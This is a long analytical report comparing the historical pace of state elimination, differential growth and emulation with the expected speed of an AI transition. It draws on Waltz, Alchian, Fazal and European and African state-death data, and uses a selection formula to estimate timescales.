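# The pace of selection among states compared with the pace of an AI transition

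## What does it mean to say that states are selected?

Selection among states is a change in which kinds of state are common that happens because some kinds survive or grow better than others. Markets select among firms in a similar way. Unprofitable firms close and profitable ones expand, so the typical firm eventually changes even if no manager changes anything. Some scholars of international politics think that war and rivalry have much the same effect on states.

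The best-known version is in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) by Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist of the realist school. Realists explain world politics by the competition of states for power and security. Waltz assumed that states live in anarchy, with no authority above them, and that they want above all to survive. Although many readers have supposed that he also assumed governments are rational, *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), by his fellow realist John Mearsheimer, shows that he did not by quoting him: "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." Waltz relied instead on selection, in which states that conform to successful practices more often rise to the top and the others "fall by the wayside".

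*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Matthew Rendall, 2022) summarises Waltz's argument that the states that flourish tend to put expedience before ideology and limit their dependence on others. They also refuse to cooperate where a partner would gain more. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had explained this selfishness by a human lust for power, and had tried to reconstruct what individual leaders were thinking. By the 1970s more and more scholars doubted that a government could be treated as a single reasoning mind. Waltz could avoid this problem by appealing to selection. Even if some leaders were muddled, vain or badly informed, the pattern would still appear, because muddled states would fall behind.

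Mearsheimer thinks that this seriously limits Waltz's theory, because a theory of selection cannot predict what a given state will do, only what tends to happen to states that act in a certain way. He doubts that it can predict even that, since international outcomes depend largely on how a few great powers behave. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which is foolish by Waltz's logic, yet both their attempts and their failure shaped the world they fought over. Waltz's argument also doesn't specify how long it takes for states to be punished for such conduct, and this gap matters more here.

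### The model of the firm

Waltz explicitly compared states with firms. He wrote that a business may blunder along and leave the market to sort out which firms happen to operate intelligently. Rendall traces this reasoning to the mid-twentieth-century economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, although Waltz's book cites none of them.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that managers cannot follow the rule of maximising profit under uncertainty, although textbook economics assumed that firms do. Each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap, so nobody can tell beforehand which decision will prove most profitable. Economists' predictions may still hold, because a firm survives if it makes some profit, whatever the reasoning behind its choices. It makes a profit by being better than its actual competitors, not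 by being perfect.

He illustrates this with travellers who leave Chicago by car, choosing their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can still predict where the traffic will be a day later. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, even though no driver has changed course.

Alchian applied the same logic to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than other firms, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. This is pure selection, in which the population changes although none of its members do, and Waltz needed the same process to operate among states.

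The analogy is weakest on death. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms do not breed, so nothing ensures that more of them are created than can survive, and competition may be too mild to leave only the best adapted. Rendall finds that her objection applies even more strongly to states, few of which have disappeared since the Second World War. Waltz's answer was that great powers are like the firms in an industry with a handful of giants, where bankruptcies are rare but fortunes still rise and fall.

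Rendall accepts the answer but points out that it changes the question, because the traits that keep a state alive may not be the traits that keep it powerful. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition and had three centuries of relative calm. Prussia stayed in and rose to dominate Germany, but ended in two lost world wars and partition. Sweden is the better model for survival, and Prussia for influence over other states. Rendall concludes that competition among the most powerful states favours those that behave as if they sought influence, even at some risk to their safety. Any claim that competition favours a certain kind of state therefore has to specify whether states are competing for survival or influence.

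### Four routes by which competition changes states

Suppose, for example, that five of ten states conscript their citizens into the army, the other five hire professional soldiers, and conscript armies win wars against professional ones. Competition could then make conscription the norm in four ways, which work at very different speeds.

Elimination is selection through the disappearance of states, by conquest, absorption or dissolution. If conquest removes three of the five states with professional armies, five of the seven remaining states have conscription, though no government has reformed anything. Elimination has this effect only if states of the weaker kind disappear more often than states of the stronger kind, and new states of the weaker kind do not replace them. The difference between the two kinds also has to last. Rendall stresses that selection needs stable traits, which in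 a state means enduring resources, institutions and habits of strategic thought. If governments switched between army systems every few years, neither system would last long enough in any state for selection to favour it. The pace of selection depends on the gap between the two kinds' death rates (the chance per year that a given state ceases to exist), and this gap cannot be large where hardly any states die.

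The advantage must also last long enough for selection to work. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), a study of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, links the growth of mass armies to the railway, which made it possible to move and supply them in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, long-range precision weapons made such armies less desirable. So conscription was the fitter arrangement only for a period, and a slow process of elimination could have barely begun by the end of it. Alchian similarly argued that new types of firm come to dominate if the new conditions last "very long".

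Differential growth is selection without elimination. All ten states survive, but the conscript states gain a larger share of world output or power. If their share of military power rises from half to four-fifths, states with conscript armies hold most of the world's military power, but counting states would not reveal the change. Waltz's reply about giant firms relies on this form of selection. It requires a lasting difference in growth, and its speed depends on the size of that difference. It is doubtful that conscription gives states a growth advantage in peacetime, since it takes young workers out of the economy, and a trait that helps a state win wars can slow its growth between them.

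Emulation means copying the technology, institutions or methods of a state that seems successful. The weaker kind of state becomes rare because states of that kind change. Waltz included this process in his theory as socialization, and Alchian treated imitation as one of the main ways firms adapt. Strictly speaking, emulation is not selection, though competition drives it. It can be much quicker than selection because a state can reform its army without being conquered. Its pace depends on the copying lag, the time between one state's first use of a capability and another state's effective use of it.

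The history of conscription shows why that lag depends on more than the time it takes to train soldiers. France called its population to arms in the *levée en masse* of 1793, though HistoryNet describes the measure as incomplete and temporary. Prussia was then moving towards a small professional army with many foreigners in it, and changed course after Napoleon beat it at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Deborah Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) follows the change from France to Prussia and then to Britain, the last major power to give up mercenaries. She counts any army of citizens fighting for their own country as a citizen army, whether they are conscripts or volunteers. She finds that states were more likely to reform after a military defeat, and when the ruling coalition was split or did not much care about the reform. A foreign example was not enough where powerful groups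 stood to lose from the change. According to Rendall, one reason for resistance was that kings who could have used mass nationalism to strengthen their armies feared it would threaten their thrones.

Copying can also spread the wrong lesson. At Auerstedt the Prussians had nearly twice as many men as the French, and Avant blames much of the disaster of 1806 on poor leadership. Arguments over the commander's cautious plan wasted time, the princes insisted on separate commands, and the king would not use spies. Better generals and a better-trained professional force would have been a sensible response, and some Prussian officers argued for this. Later Prussian victories nevertheless made the citizen army the international model. Alchian's warning about chance applies here. In a game he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins, each pair stopping when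 the players draw level, and a few pairs are still playing after a thousand years by chance alone. Long success is therefore poor evidence of merit until one knows how many players started. There are so few great powers that their imitators can hardly correct for this.

Anticipation means acting on an expected danger or advantage before experience has shown it. A government might introduce conscription, for example, because it foresees a war that it would otherwise lose. This is potentially the fastest route, since the change can come before the event that would otherwise force it. Leaders must believe the forecast and have the political strength to act on it, and the speed of the change depends on how early the warning comes and how long the preparation takes. Napoleon III wanted a mass conscript army to meet the Prussian threat, but domestic opposition prevented it, and France adopted much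 of the Prussian system only after losing the war of 1870. Alchian would also have expected forecasts to disagree, because people who reason carefully from the best evidence still reach different conclusions when the future is uncertain, and their choices taken together may look random.

### Why speed matters for AI

Competition between states could leave all of them with arrangements that none of them wanted, even if every AI faithfully did what its owner wanted, whether that owner was a person, a company or a government. This problem is separate from the risk that AI systems will disobey the people who run them, which is the subject of much of the worry about advanced AI. Suppose most governments would like to keep human beings in their armies, offices and courts, because they value this or because their citizens insist on it. If a rival hands the same work to AI and gets a cheaper army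 and a faster administration, the others must follow or fall behind.

The history of conscription suggests what people might lose if states need them less. Avant describes how reformers who pressed for citizen armies saw them as part of a new relationship with the state, in which the people were sovereign and had a duty to defend it. A state that used machines to fight and lived off what machines produced would not need its citizens' military service or much of their labour. It could still treat them well, but it would have one less reason to do so. Some writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the broader process in which people lose influence as economies, states and cultures come to depend less on them, without any AI seizing power.

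This reasoning is weakest in its claim that governments "must" follow their rivals. A government can keep refusing unless something happens to it or it changes its mind. If the pressure comes from elimination, some of the governments that refuse have to lose their states while the arrangements are still taking shape. If it comes from differential growth, they have to shrink enough relative to the others to lose their influence. Emulation requires only that they see a rival succeed and manage to copy it.

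Fear of elimination may well be enough to change how states act before anyone conquers them. But this fear works through anticipation, so it can push governments in more than one direction. Leaders who expect to be overtaken may rush to adopt AI, while those who foresee that everyone will be worse off may try to agree on limits, an option that Alchian's travellers did not have. How reasonable the fear is depends on how fast rivals could destroy or outgrow a state that held back, so the argument that rivalry will override what owners want rests partly on timing.

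This report compares how long selection among states takes with how long the AI transition lasts. The first is the number of years before survival or growth has changed, by some stated amount, which kinds of state are common or hold most of the power. The second is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economic, scientific, administrative and military work. States have seldom died in recent decades, and many forecasts put the main changes from AI within years, so selection could take much longer than the transition.

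Selection also has less time to work than the whole length of the transition. It cannot begin until some states have handed over much of their work to AI and others have held back. It also cannot consistently favor one arrangement if the technology keeps changing which one is best. Alchian wrote that in a changing environment nobody can properly compare the results of different actions, and "trial and error becomes survival or death". A state might then come through the transition because its arrangements suited one year's AI, and find them useless against the next year's.

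## How quickly have states been eliminated in the past?

Most figures for how often states die are based on one list, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)*, which covers members of the international system from 1816 to the end of 2024. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal relied largely on this list for the first systematic study of state death, meaning a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Roughly half the states on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death* (2007). Most of those that disappeared were German and Italian states, lost when Prussia and Piedmont unified those countries between 1859 and 1871. Of some 206 states that have existed since 1816, Fazal counts about 50 that other states conquered. Many later regained independence, as most of the countries that Nazi Germany overran did in 1945, and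 a conquest that lasts five years does little to change which kinds of state are common.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) used event history analysis, which estimates what raises or lowers the risk of an event over time, and found that a state's power was only weakly linked to its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This complicates theories of selection, because conquest that eliminates states mainly because of their location can leave the mix of kinds of state largely unchanged.

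Dividing such counts by the number of state-years (the number of states existing each year, added up over all the years) gives a death rate. The Correlates of War list averages a little over forty states a year from 1816 to 1945, or some 5,600 state-years. Nearly all of Fazal's 50 conquests fall in that period, so a state on the list had a little under a 1 per cent risk of conquest each year. From 1946 to 2016 the list has about 10,000 state-years and only two or three conquests, a risk of one in several thousand a year. North Vietnam took South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 but lost it within seven months. These estimates are rough, but the drop is too large to disappear under a different way of counting.

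In *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), the political scientist J. C. Sharman reports that fewer than one state in a thousand disappears each year, compared with more than one American firm in ten. His rate for states fits the decades since 1945. Fazal's count of conquests implies a rate nearly ten times higher before then, though still less than a tenth of the rate among firms. Countries too small to defend themselves, which were Sharman's main interest, have multiplied since 1945, although selection by war should have removed them.

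However, the comparison is flawed because business registers include the small, young firms that account for most closures each year, while the usual register of states left out most small states.

### The missing states

Before 1920, the main test for inclusion in the Correlates of War list of states was whether Britain and France both kept a diplomat there of at least chargé d'affaires rank, according to *Before Colonization*, a book review in the Asian Review of Books. By this test, the world had 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. South and Southeast Asia had none, although Europeans had been fighting, trading and signing treaties with rulers there for centuries.

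Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths have spent more than a decade on an alternative dataset of states. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset* (Griffiths and Butcher, 2013) presented the first version, which required a population of at least 100,000 and counted 134 states in 1816 and 363 over the whole period to 2011. The number of states at any one time fell steeply in the middle of the nineteenth century, reached its lowest point in 1912 and rose quickly after 1945. The second version requires a population of only 10,000, together with autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is uncontested or that the relevant powers acknowledge. It contains 482 states between 1816 and 2016, with about 219 in 1820. The world therefore had more states two centuries ago than it has now, as *Before Colonization* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2025) concludes.

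Other ways of counting states give different histories. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, counts 36 states in 1820 and 195 in 2020, which makes the two centuries look like a long rise. In Butcher and Griffiths's count, the number of states collapsed before it rose. Butcher, on Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* page (2025), calls this collapse perhaps the "largest state extinction event in history".

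Their count and the Correlates of War list converge around the First World War, when the list had a little over forty members. If the true number was by then about fifty, the number of states had fallen by about 1.6 per cent a year since 1820. The death rate must have been higher, because new states kept appearing, such as Dagestan, which lasted only from 1834 to 1859. So the death rate in the nineteenth century was perhaps twice the rate implied by the list of recognised states, and at least ten times the rate Sharman gives.

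*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) gives end dates for the 120 states that the second version added, most of them small. These dates, sorted by decade below, show when the states were lost.

| Period | Exits among the 120 added states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1819 | 6 | Jaisalmer, Tonk |
| 1820s | 8 | Vientiane, Riau |
| 1830s | 10 | Jambi, Nupe |
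| 1840s | 9 | Lucca, Buleleng |
| 1850s | 4 | Dagestan, Walo |
| 1860s | 20 | Twelve German states in 1866 |
| 1870s | 5 | Fiji, Harrar |
| 1880s | 17 | Jolof, Sarawak |
| 1890s | 21 | Benin, Bunyoro |
| 1900s | 16 | Badung, Trarza |
| After 1909 | 4 | Gowa, Aussa |

Of the 120 exits, 54 (45 per cent) fall between 1880 and 1909, and 38 of those were in Africa. The other peak came in 1866, with twelve German states. Most of them kept their princes and parliaments when they joined the Prussian-led federation, but they count as exits because they gave up an independent foreign policy. Jaisalmer and Tonk count for the same reason, although their rulers stayed on their thrones under British supervision until 1947.

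These 120 states are not a fair sample of all 482, because the lower population threshold brought in the smallest ones. The dates are also inexact. Butcher and Griffiths first dated the end of Fouta Djallon, in West Africa, to 1896 and later changed it to 1887, which puts it in a different decade. The list includes the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar three times, ending in 1842, 1883 and 1900.

Not all the conquerors were European. Siam destroyed Vientiane, and the Yoruba state of Ibadan destroyed its neighbour Ijaye in 1862. Menelik, later emperor of Ethiopia, conquered a group of small Muslim and pagan kingdoms between 1882 and 1897, according to a history quoted in Seshat's *Political and Cultural Relations*, part of a databank on past societies. Colonial powers eliminated the most states, but they entered regions where states were already conquering one another. Griffiths and Butcher found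 that new states kept forming while others died, especially in Africa. The number of states declined more steadily in South and Southeast Asia.

### Weakness or lack of recognition?

In *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, the sociologist David Strang (1991) found that polities the Western powers recognised as sovereign were much less likely to become colonies than unrecognised ones, and much less likely to merge or dissolve than dependencies. Strang argues that the balance of power cannot easily account for such large differences. The states that disappeared in this wave could not stand up to European armies, but Portugal and Ecuador could not have held off Britain in the 1880s any more than many African kingdoms could, and neither became a colony.

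Strang's explanation is that the European states formed a community whose members recognised one another and treated outsiders by different rules. Nineteenth-century lawyers said so openly. W. E. Hall, whose treatise on international law Strang quotes, held that this law was a product of European civilisation, and that a state outside that civilisation had to join the community formally, with the consent of at least some of its members. Until it joined, it was not protected by the promises its neighbours made to each other.

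States gained recognition partly by being strong. Ethiopia beat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and obtained Italy's recognition of its independence in the same year. Japan escaped its unequal treaties as its army and industry grew. Strang's comparison therefore can't show that recognition alone saved any state. But so many weak recognized states survived that it is hard to argue that weakness alone was fatal.

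His finding also bears on Fazal's. The Correlates of War list included only states that Britain and France had recognised, so it left out the polities most at risk. Her result that power did little for survival therefore applies to states that had already gained recognition. Among the hundreds that had not, military strength may have mattered more, at least in delaying the end. But when almost every polity disappears, strong or weak, the stronger ones do not become more common. The Sokoto Caliphate was among the largest states in Africa, and Britain conquered it in 1903, within a few years of its much smaller neighbours.

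The wave of eliminations changed which kinds of state exist. Butcher and Griffiths divide nineteenth-century states into "billiard balls", which had a central government and clear borders, and "bull's-eyes", where a ruler's authority faded with distance from the capital and could overlap with a neighbour's. Outside Europe and East Asia, most states were bull's-eyes, in which local lords ruled as vassals with considerable freedom. Today nearly all states are billiard balls or close to it. One of the most common forms of state became rare in about a century, and much of that decline came from states being eliminated.

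Elimination accounts for only part of the spread of the modern state. Some surviving states, such as Siam, rebuilt their administrations on the European model. Many eliminated states, including Korea and Cambodia, later regained independence as modern states. Colonial governments had often ruled through the institutions of the kingdoms they replaced, so those institutions could outlast the kingdoms. There is also little sign that competition among the bull's-eye states was pushing them towards central rule before the Europeans came. Butcher and Griffiths find that war and trade led rulers to decentralise as often as to centralise. They think the main limit on central rule was the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas.

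### The consolidation of Europe

Europe is the standard example of slow elimination. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that as armies grew more expensive, only large states could afford them, and the territory those states won paid for further wars. In 1975 he put the number of European polities at about 500 in the sixteenth century and about 25 in his own day. In his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, he estimated 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. The starting points differ by a factor of two and a half, but over such a long period both sets of estimates imply a net loss of only about half a per cent a year.

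*The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson 2016) replaces these estimates with a map of the borders of every European state between 1100 and 1790. It counts a territory as a state if the territory could raise taxes, was not occupied by a foreign power, and did not share its ruler with another territory. This definition includes many members of the Holy Roman Empire that other historians treat as parts of a larger whole. The county of Nassau, for instance, enters the data in 1160. Two brothers split it in 1255, and one half split into three after a death in 1303. One of those three later conquered the other two.

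The results go against Tilly in two ways. First, the median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to fewer than 300 in 1790. The average grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790 because of a few very large states. Second, small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. Abramson's explanation is that rulers could buy armies before mass conscription, and trading cities had the money to do so. In the fifteenth century, Venice's revenue was 60 per cent greater than France's.

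In Abramson's data, the number of states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a drop of less than a fifth in three hundred years of frequent war. The net loss was about 0.07 per cent a year, even lower than Sharman's figure. More states died than the net figure shows, because divisions like those of Nassau created new states that replaced many of them.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, used the same borders to defend much of Tilly's argument. They objected that a simple count of states gives a single abbey as much weight as France. Their measure is the probability that two places picked at random in Europe belong to the same state, calculated by squaring each state's share of Europe's territory and adding up the squares. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is equivalent to going from eleven equally sized states to a little over four.

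They then matched changes in borders to a list of 346 wars between states. Large states gained far more territory in wartime than in peacetime, and states that had already won land by war went on to win more. Small states were eliminated much more often than large ones in wartime, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, often through dynastic unions. This peacetime pattern helps explain why Abramson found that larger states were at greater risk overall.

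The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Cederman and colleagues themselves find little support for a drastic Darwinian process that worked only through conquest and absorption. Before 1790, war mostly made some states much bigger without eliminating the others.

In *Social Evolution of International Politics* (2010), the political scientist Shiping Tang argues that a world of conquest gradually brings about its own end. In his account, each round of conquest eliminates the easiest victims and leaves larger states that are harder to conquer. He cites the long decline in the number of states in ancient China and in Europe as evidence of this. Aggressors then fail more often, governments notice, and after 1945 most of them settle for security within their own borders.

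The falling numbers support that step of Tang's argument reasonably well. They can't show that elimination produced the rest, because the argument also depends on governments learning from failed conquests. The trend has also since reversed. Territorial concentration in Europe peaked at about 0.37 during the Second World War and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had not been that fragmented since the early seventeenth century. If conquest became rare only because the remaining states were too big to conquer, the dozens of small states that have appeared since 1945 should have been in great danger, but almost all of them have survived.

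### Conquests that took years

Averages over centuries can hide short bursts of elimination. The best-known case is ancient China, where the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals in nine years: Han in 230 BC, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221. These conquests contradict any theory that elimination is inherently slow.

The build-up took much longer. About 125 years passed between Qin's first reforms and its final campaigns. In the 350s BC the minister Shang Yang began to reorganise Qin around farming and war. He registered households, made them liable for taxes and military service, and tied rank to success in battle. In 316 BC Qin took the Sichuan basin, which gave it grain and people that its rivals could not easily reach. In 260 BC it destroyed the main army of Zhao, its strongest remaining opponent, at Changping, but its rivals held out for another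 thirty years. Earlier wars had already reduced well over a hundred states to seven.

The Qin dynasty then collapsed within fifteen years of its victory, but the Han dynasty that followed kept much of Qin's system of appointed officials and written law. How long a state lasts is therefore a poor guide to how long its institutions last.

The German states disappeared even faster, and after a shorter build-up. In 1790, when Abramson's data end, the Holy Roman Empire still contained some 300 territories, many of them tiny. France then annexed the left bank of the Rhine, and a treaty of 1801 promised the princes who had lost land there compensation elsewhere in Germany. In 1803 a committee of the Empire's parliament, guided by France and Russia, compensated them with nearly all the principalities of the Church and 45 of the 51 free cities. In 1806 sixteen princes left the Empire for a confederation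 under Napoleon and absorbed dozens of smaller neighbours, and the last emperor abdicated. By 1815 only 39 states remained. In the data of Cederman and colleagues, territorial concentration jumped with the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the century.

The settlement of 1803 is the best historical evidence that a new military advantage can quickly lead to the elimination of states, because France had raised its first mass army only ten years earlier. But the states eliminated had been unable to defend themselves for centuries. They had survived because imperial law and the emperor protected them, and because Austria, Prussia and France would not let one another take them. When French victories broke that arrangement, the larger German states divided up the smaller ones within three years, mostly by negotiation.

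European states conquered most of Africa in about three decades. In 1880 they ruled roughly a tenth of the continent, mostly near the coasts. By 1914 they ruled nearly all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. Yet the Portuguese had been on the West African coast since the fifteenth century, and for four hundred years disease and African armies had kept Europeans from going far inland. In 1824 the kingdom of Asante, in what is now Ghana, defeated a British force and killed the governor who led it. Fifty years later another British expedition burned the Asante capital, and in 1901 Britain annexed the kingdom. Between the 1824 defeat and the annexation, quinine had made malaria less deadly to Europeans, steamships had let them travel inland by river, and breech-loading rifles had given small forces much more firepower.

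These inventions rested on a century of industrial growth in Europe. Once several powers could take territory easily, rivalry determined the speed of conquest, because each had reason to act before the others did. This is Fazal's buffer problem on the scale of a continent. Ethiopia defended itself at Adwa with large numbers of imported rifles, so the advantage could be copied, but most African states had too little time, or too little access to the arms trade, to do the same.

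The final conquests took nine years in China, three in Germany and about thirty in Africa, no longer than many forecasts allow for an AI transition. The advantages behind them took from about a decade to more than a century to build up. AI could lead to the elimination of states within a few years only if a lead grew much faster than any of these, or if some states were already at the mercy of others and survived because something protected them, as is true of many states today.

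### The norm against conquest

In Fazal's view, states are protected mainly by a norm against conquest, the shared expectation that states do not take over other states or redraw their borders by force. She credits the United States with building and supporting this norm since 1945. She warned in *State Death* that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences shifted enough to erode it.

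*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) disputes that the norm explains the figures. It repeats the test for the developing world and finds no fall in the death rate of sovereign states after 1945. Deaths did fall among "territorial contenders", a wider class of organisations that control territory without being sovereign states. This is odd, because the norm is supposed to protect sovereign states. A possible reason is that recognised states outside Europe seldom died before 1945 either, so their death rate could not fall much. The drop Fazal found would then mostly reflect Europe, where German and Italian unification and two world wars had caused most of the deaths of recognised states.

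The norm has also covered less than its name suggests. *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to seize whole countries became very rare, while attempts to seize small pieces of them stayed fairly common. These smaller seizures can do great harm without changing the number of states.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an attack on a whole country. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal called it the most threatening test of the norm against territorial conquest since the Second World War. By the start of 2026 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine and claimed to have annexed five of its regions, but Ukraine was still a state.

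The United States, which Fazal saw as the guardian of the norm against conquest, has meanwhile begun to question it. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. A year later, American troops seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York. Venezuela kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations, so this was not a state death. It fits Fazal's description of the years after 1945, when powerful states replaced foreign governments they disliked but left the states themselves in place.

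How much the death rate would rise without American support depends on what else keeps it low. Cederman and colleagues point to Russia's difficulties in Ukraine as a sign that nationalism, as well as the norm against conquest, makes large conquests very hard. People who think of themselves as a nation go on fighting an occupier regardless of who governs the United States. Nationalism would give little protection to a microstate with no army and a few thousand inhabitants, which a larger neighbour could occupy within hours.

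## How long would elimination need to change which kinds of state exist?

Population geneticists have a simple formula for how fast a favoured gene spreads, and it can also be used to estimate how long different death rates among states would take to change the mix of states. Suppose the world contains two kinds of state, and the weaker kind dies more often. Let p be the share of states that are of the fitter kind. The odds of the fitter kind are p/(1 − p), the number of fitter states for each weaker one. With one fitter state to every nine weaker ones, p is 0.1 and the odds are 1/9.

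Let s be the extra death rate of the weaker kind, meaning its yearly death rate minus that of the fitter kind. If s stays constant, the odds grow by a factor of e^(st) in t years, where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. Write p₀ for the fitter kind's share at the start and p₁ for its share at the end. Solving for the time gives:

t = (1/s) × ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))]

The expression in square brackets is the odds at the end divided by the odds at the start, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the fitter kind spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of states, its odds rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. Since ln 81 is about 4.39, the spread takes about 4.39/s years.

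The table applies the formula to several death rates, assuming that the weaker kind of state dies at the rate shown and the fitter kind never dies.

| Extra death rate s, per year | Comparable death rate | From 10% to 90% of states | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | Conquest since 1945 | 17,600 years | 8,800 years |
| 0.001 | Sharman's upper limit for states | 4,400 years | 2,200 years |
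| 0.01 | Conquest of recognised states, 1816–1945 | 440 years | 220 years |
| 0.02 | Nineteenth-century states, including small and unrecognised ones | 220 years | 110 years |
| 0.1 | American firms | 44 years | 22 years |
| 0.44 | None of the above | 10 years | 5 years |

The starting share matters much less than s. A kind of state that starts as one of 195 states needs 7.5/s years to reach 90 per cent, which is less than twice as long as a kind that starts with a tenth of them needs, whereas a tenfold fall in s makes the time ten times as long.

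For the change to finish in ten years, s must be about 0.44, which means that over a third of the remaining weaker states disappear each year. The fastest conquests on record were slower. Between 1880 and 1914, European rule spread from about a tenth of Africa's territory to at least nine-tenths. That is the same 81-fold rise in odds, and it implies an s of about 0.13. During Qin's final campaigns, its rivals disappeared at a rate of between a sixth and a fifth a year.

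If one state in a thousand died each year, today's 195 states would lose about two in a decade. Suppose twenty of the 195 were the fitter kind and both losses fell on the others. The fitter kind's share would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. For that share to reach 90 per cent with no new states appearing, 173 of the other 175 would have to disappear.

### Where the formula goes wrong

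Most of these times are probably too short, because s is only the difference between two death rates. If weaker states died at 1.2 per cent a year and fitter ones at 0.8 per cent, the average death rate could match the rate before 1945, but s would be 0.004 and the fitter kind would take 1,100 years to spread. Deaths that depend on location, like those of Fazal's buffer states, add nothing to s unless weaker states are also more likely to be in dangerous places.

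New states complicate the calculation further, because the formula holds if no new states replace the eliminated ones, or if new states belong to each kind in the same proportions as the survivors. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people usually learn from many others at once, so a cultural trait has no clear parent and no line of descent through which selection could build it up. This casts doubt on the second condition, because founders of states also borrow from many sources. India, for example, took its parliamentary system from Britain and much of its thinking about a bill of rights from the United States.

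Existing states also change from within. Suppose governments of the fitter kind give up their arrangement at a rate of u per year. The fitter kind's share then levels off at 1 − u/s, or falls to zero if u is larger than s. If s is 0.01, an arrangement that governments keep for less than a century on average cannot spread by elimination. Biologists met the same problem when they asked whether competition between groups could preserve altruism, since selfish individuals do better than altruists inside every group. According to *Nonlinear group survival in Kimura's model for the evolution of altruism* (2013), groups would have to die out about as fast as selection works within them, and there seems to be little evidence that they do.

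The formula can also overestimate the time needed. If a new state of the fitter kind took every vacant place, the spread from 10 to 90 per cent would take 2.2/s years, half the time in the table. A conqueror can gain soldiers and taxes with each victory, which raises s. And several states sometimes die together, as twelve German ones did in 1866. If a weapon or a war threatened most of the weaker states at once, the average of earlier decades would be a poor guide. The formula therefore can't rule out a takeover within ten years, but it shows how extreme the death rate would have to be.

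### Clans in New Guinea

States are too few and disappear too rarely to test these figures well, but clans die out more often. In *Can group-functional behaviors evolve by cultural group selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gathered ethnographers' records of how often groups in New Guinea went extinct. They wanted to know whether competition between groups could spread customs that help a group as a whole.

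Peter Turchin, who studies how large societies evolve, summarises their figures. The share of groups that went extinct in each 25-year generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent across peoples, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Among the Mae Enga of the highlands it was 18 per cent. Typically a clan lost a war with a neighbour, and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives.

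A loss of 16.7 per cent in 25 years is a yearly death rate of about 0.0073. If all the extinct clans had the weaker customs, the formula gives 600 years for better customs to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of clans. The lowest rate in the sample gives about 6,800 years and the highest about 290. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a custom that helped its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it isn't independent evidence because both estimates start from the same extinctions.

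Even these figures may overstate how fast selection works. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich acknowledge in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002) that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs the winners had and the losers lacked. Some clans may have had bad luck or bad neighbours, in which case their elimination would not have favoured any custom.

A better documented case comes from southern Sudan, where the Nuer expanded rapidly at the expense of the Dinka in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's, helped hold together larger tribes, which could put more men into a fight. In this case, both the trait and the way it produced victories are known. The case also shows that selection between small societies can work within a few generations when one side has a large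 and lasting advantage.

Many Dinka survived and became Nuer, much as defeated clansmen in New Guinea joined the clans that took them in. Richerson and colleagues argue that cultural selection only needs groups to break up, not their members to die, because newcomers tend to conform to their hosts. This is plausible for a few refugee families in a strange village, but less so for a conquered nation of millions, which may keep its language, schools and loyalties and later regain its independence. Elimination may therefore remove a clan's customs more thoroughly than a state's.

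New Guinea also puzzled Turchin because no large states arose there. He thinks war was the main force behind the growth of large states, and war was common in the highlands. By one estimate, 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war. Farming in New Guinea is also nearly as old as in the Fertile Crescent.

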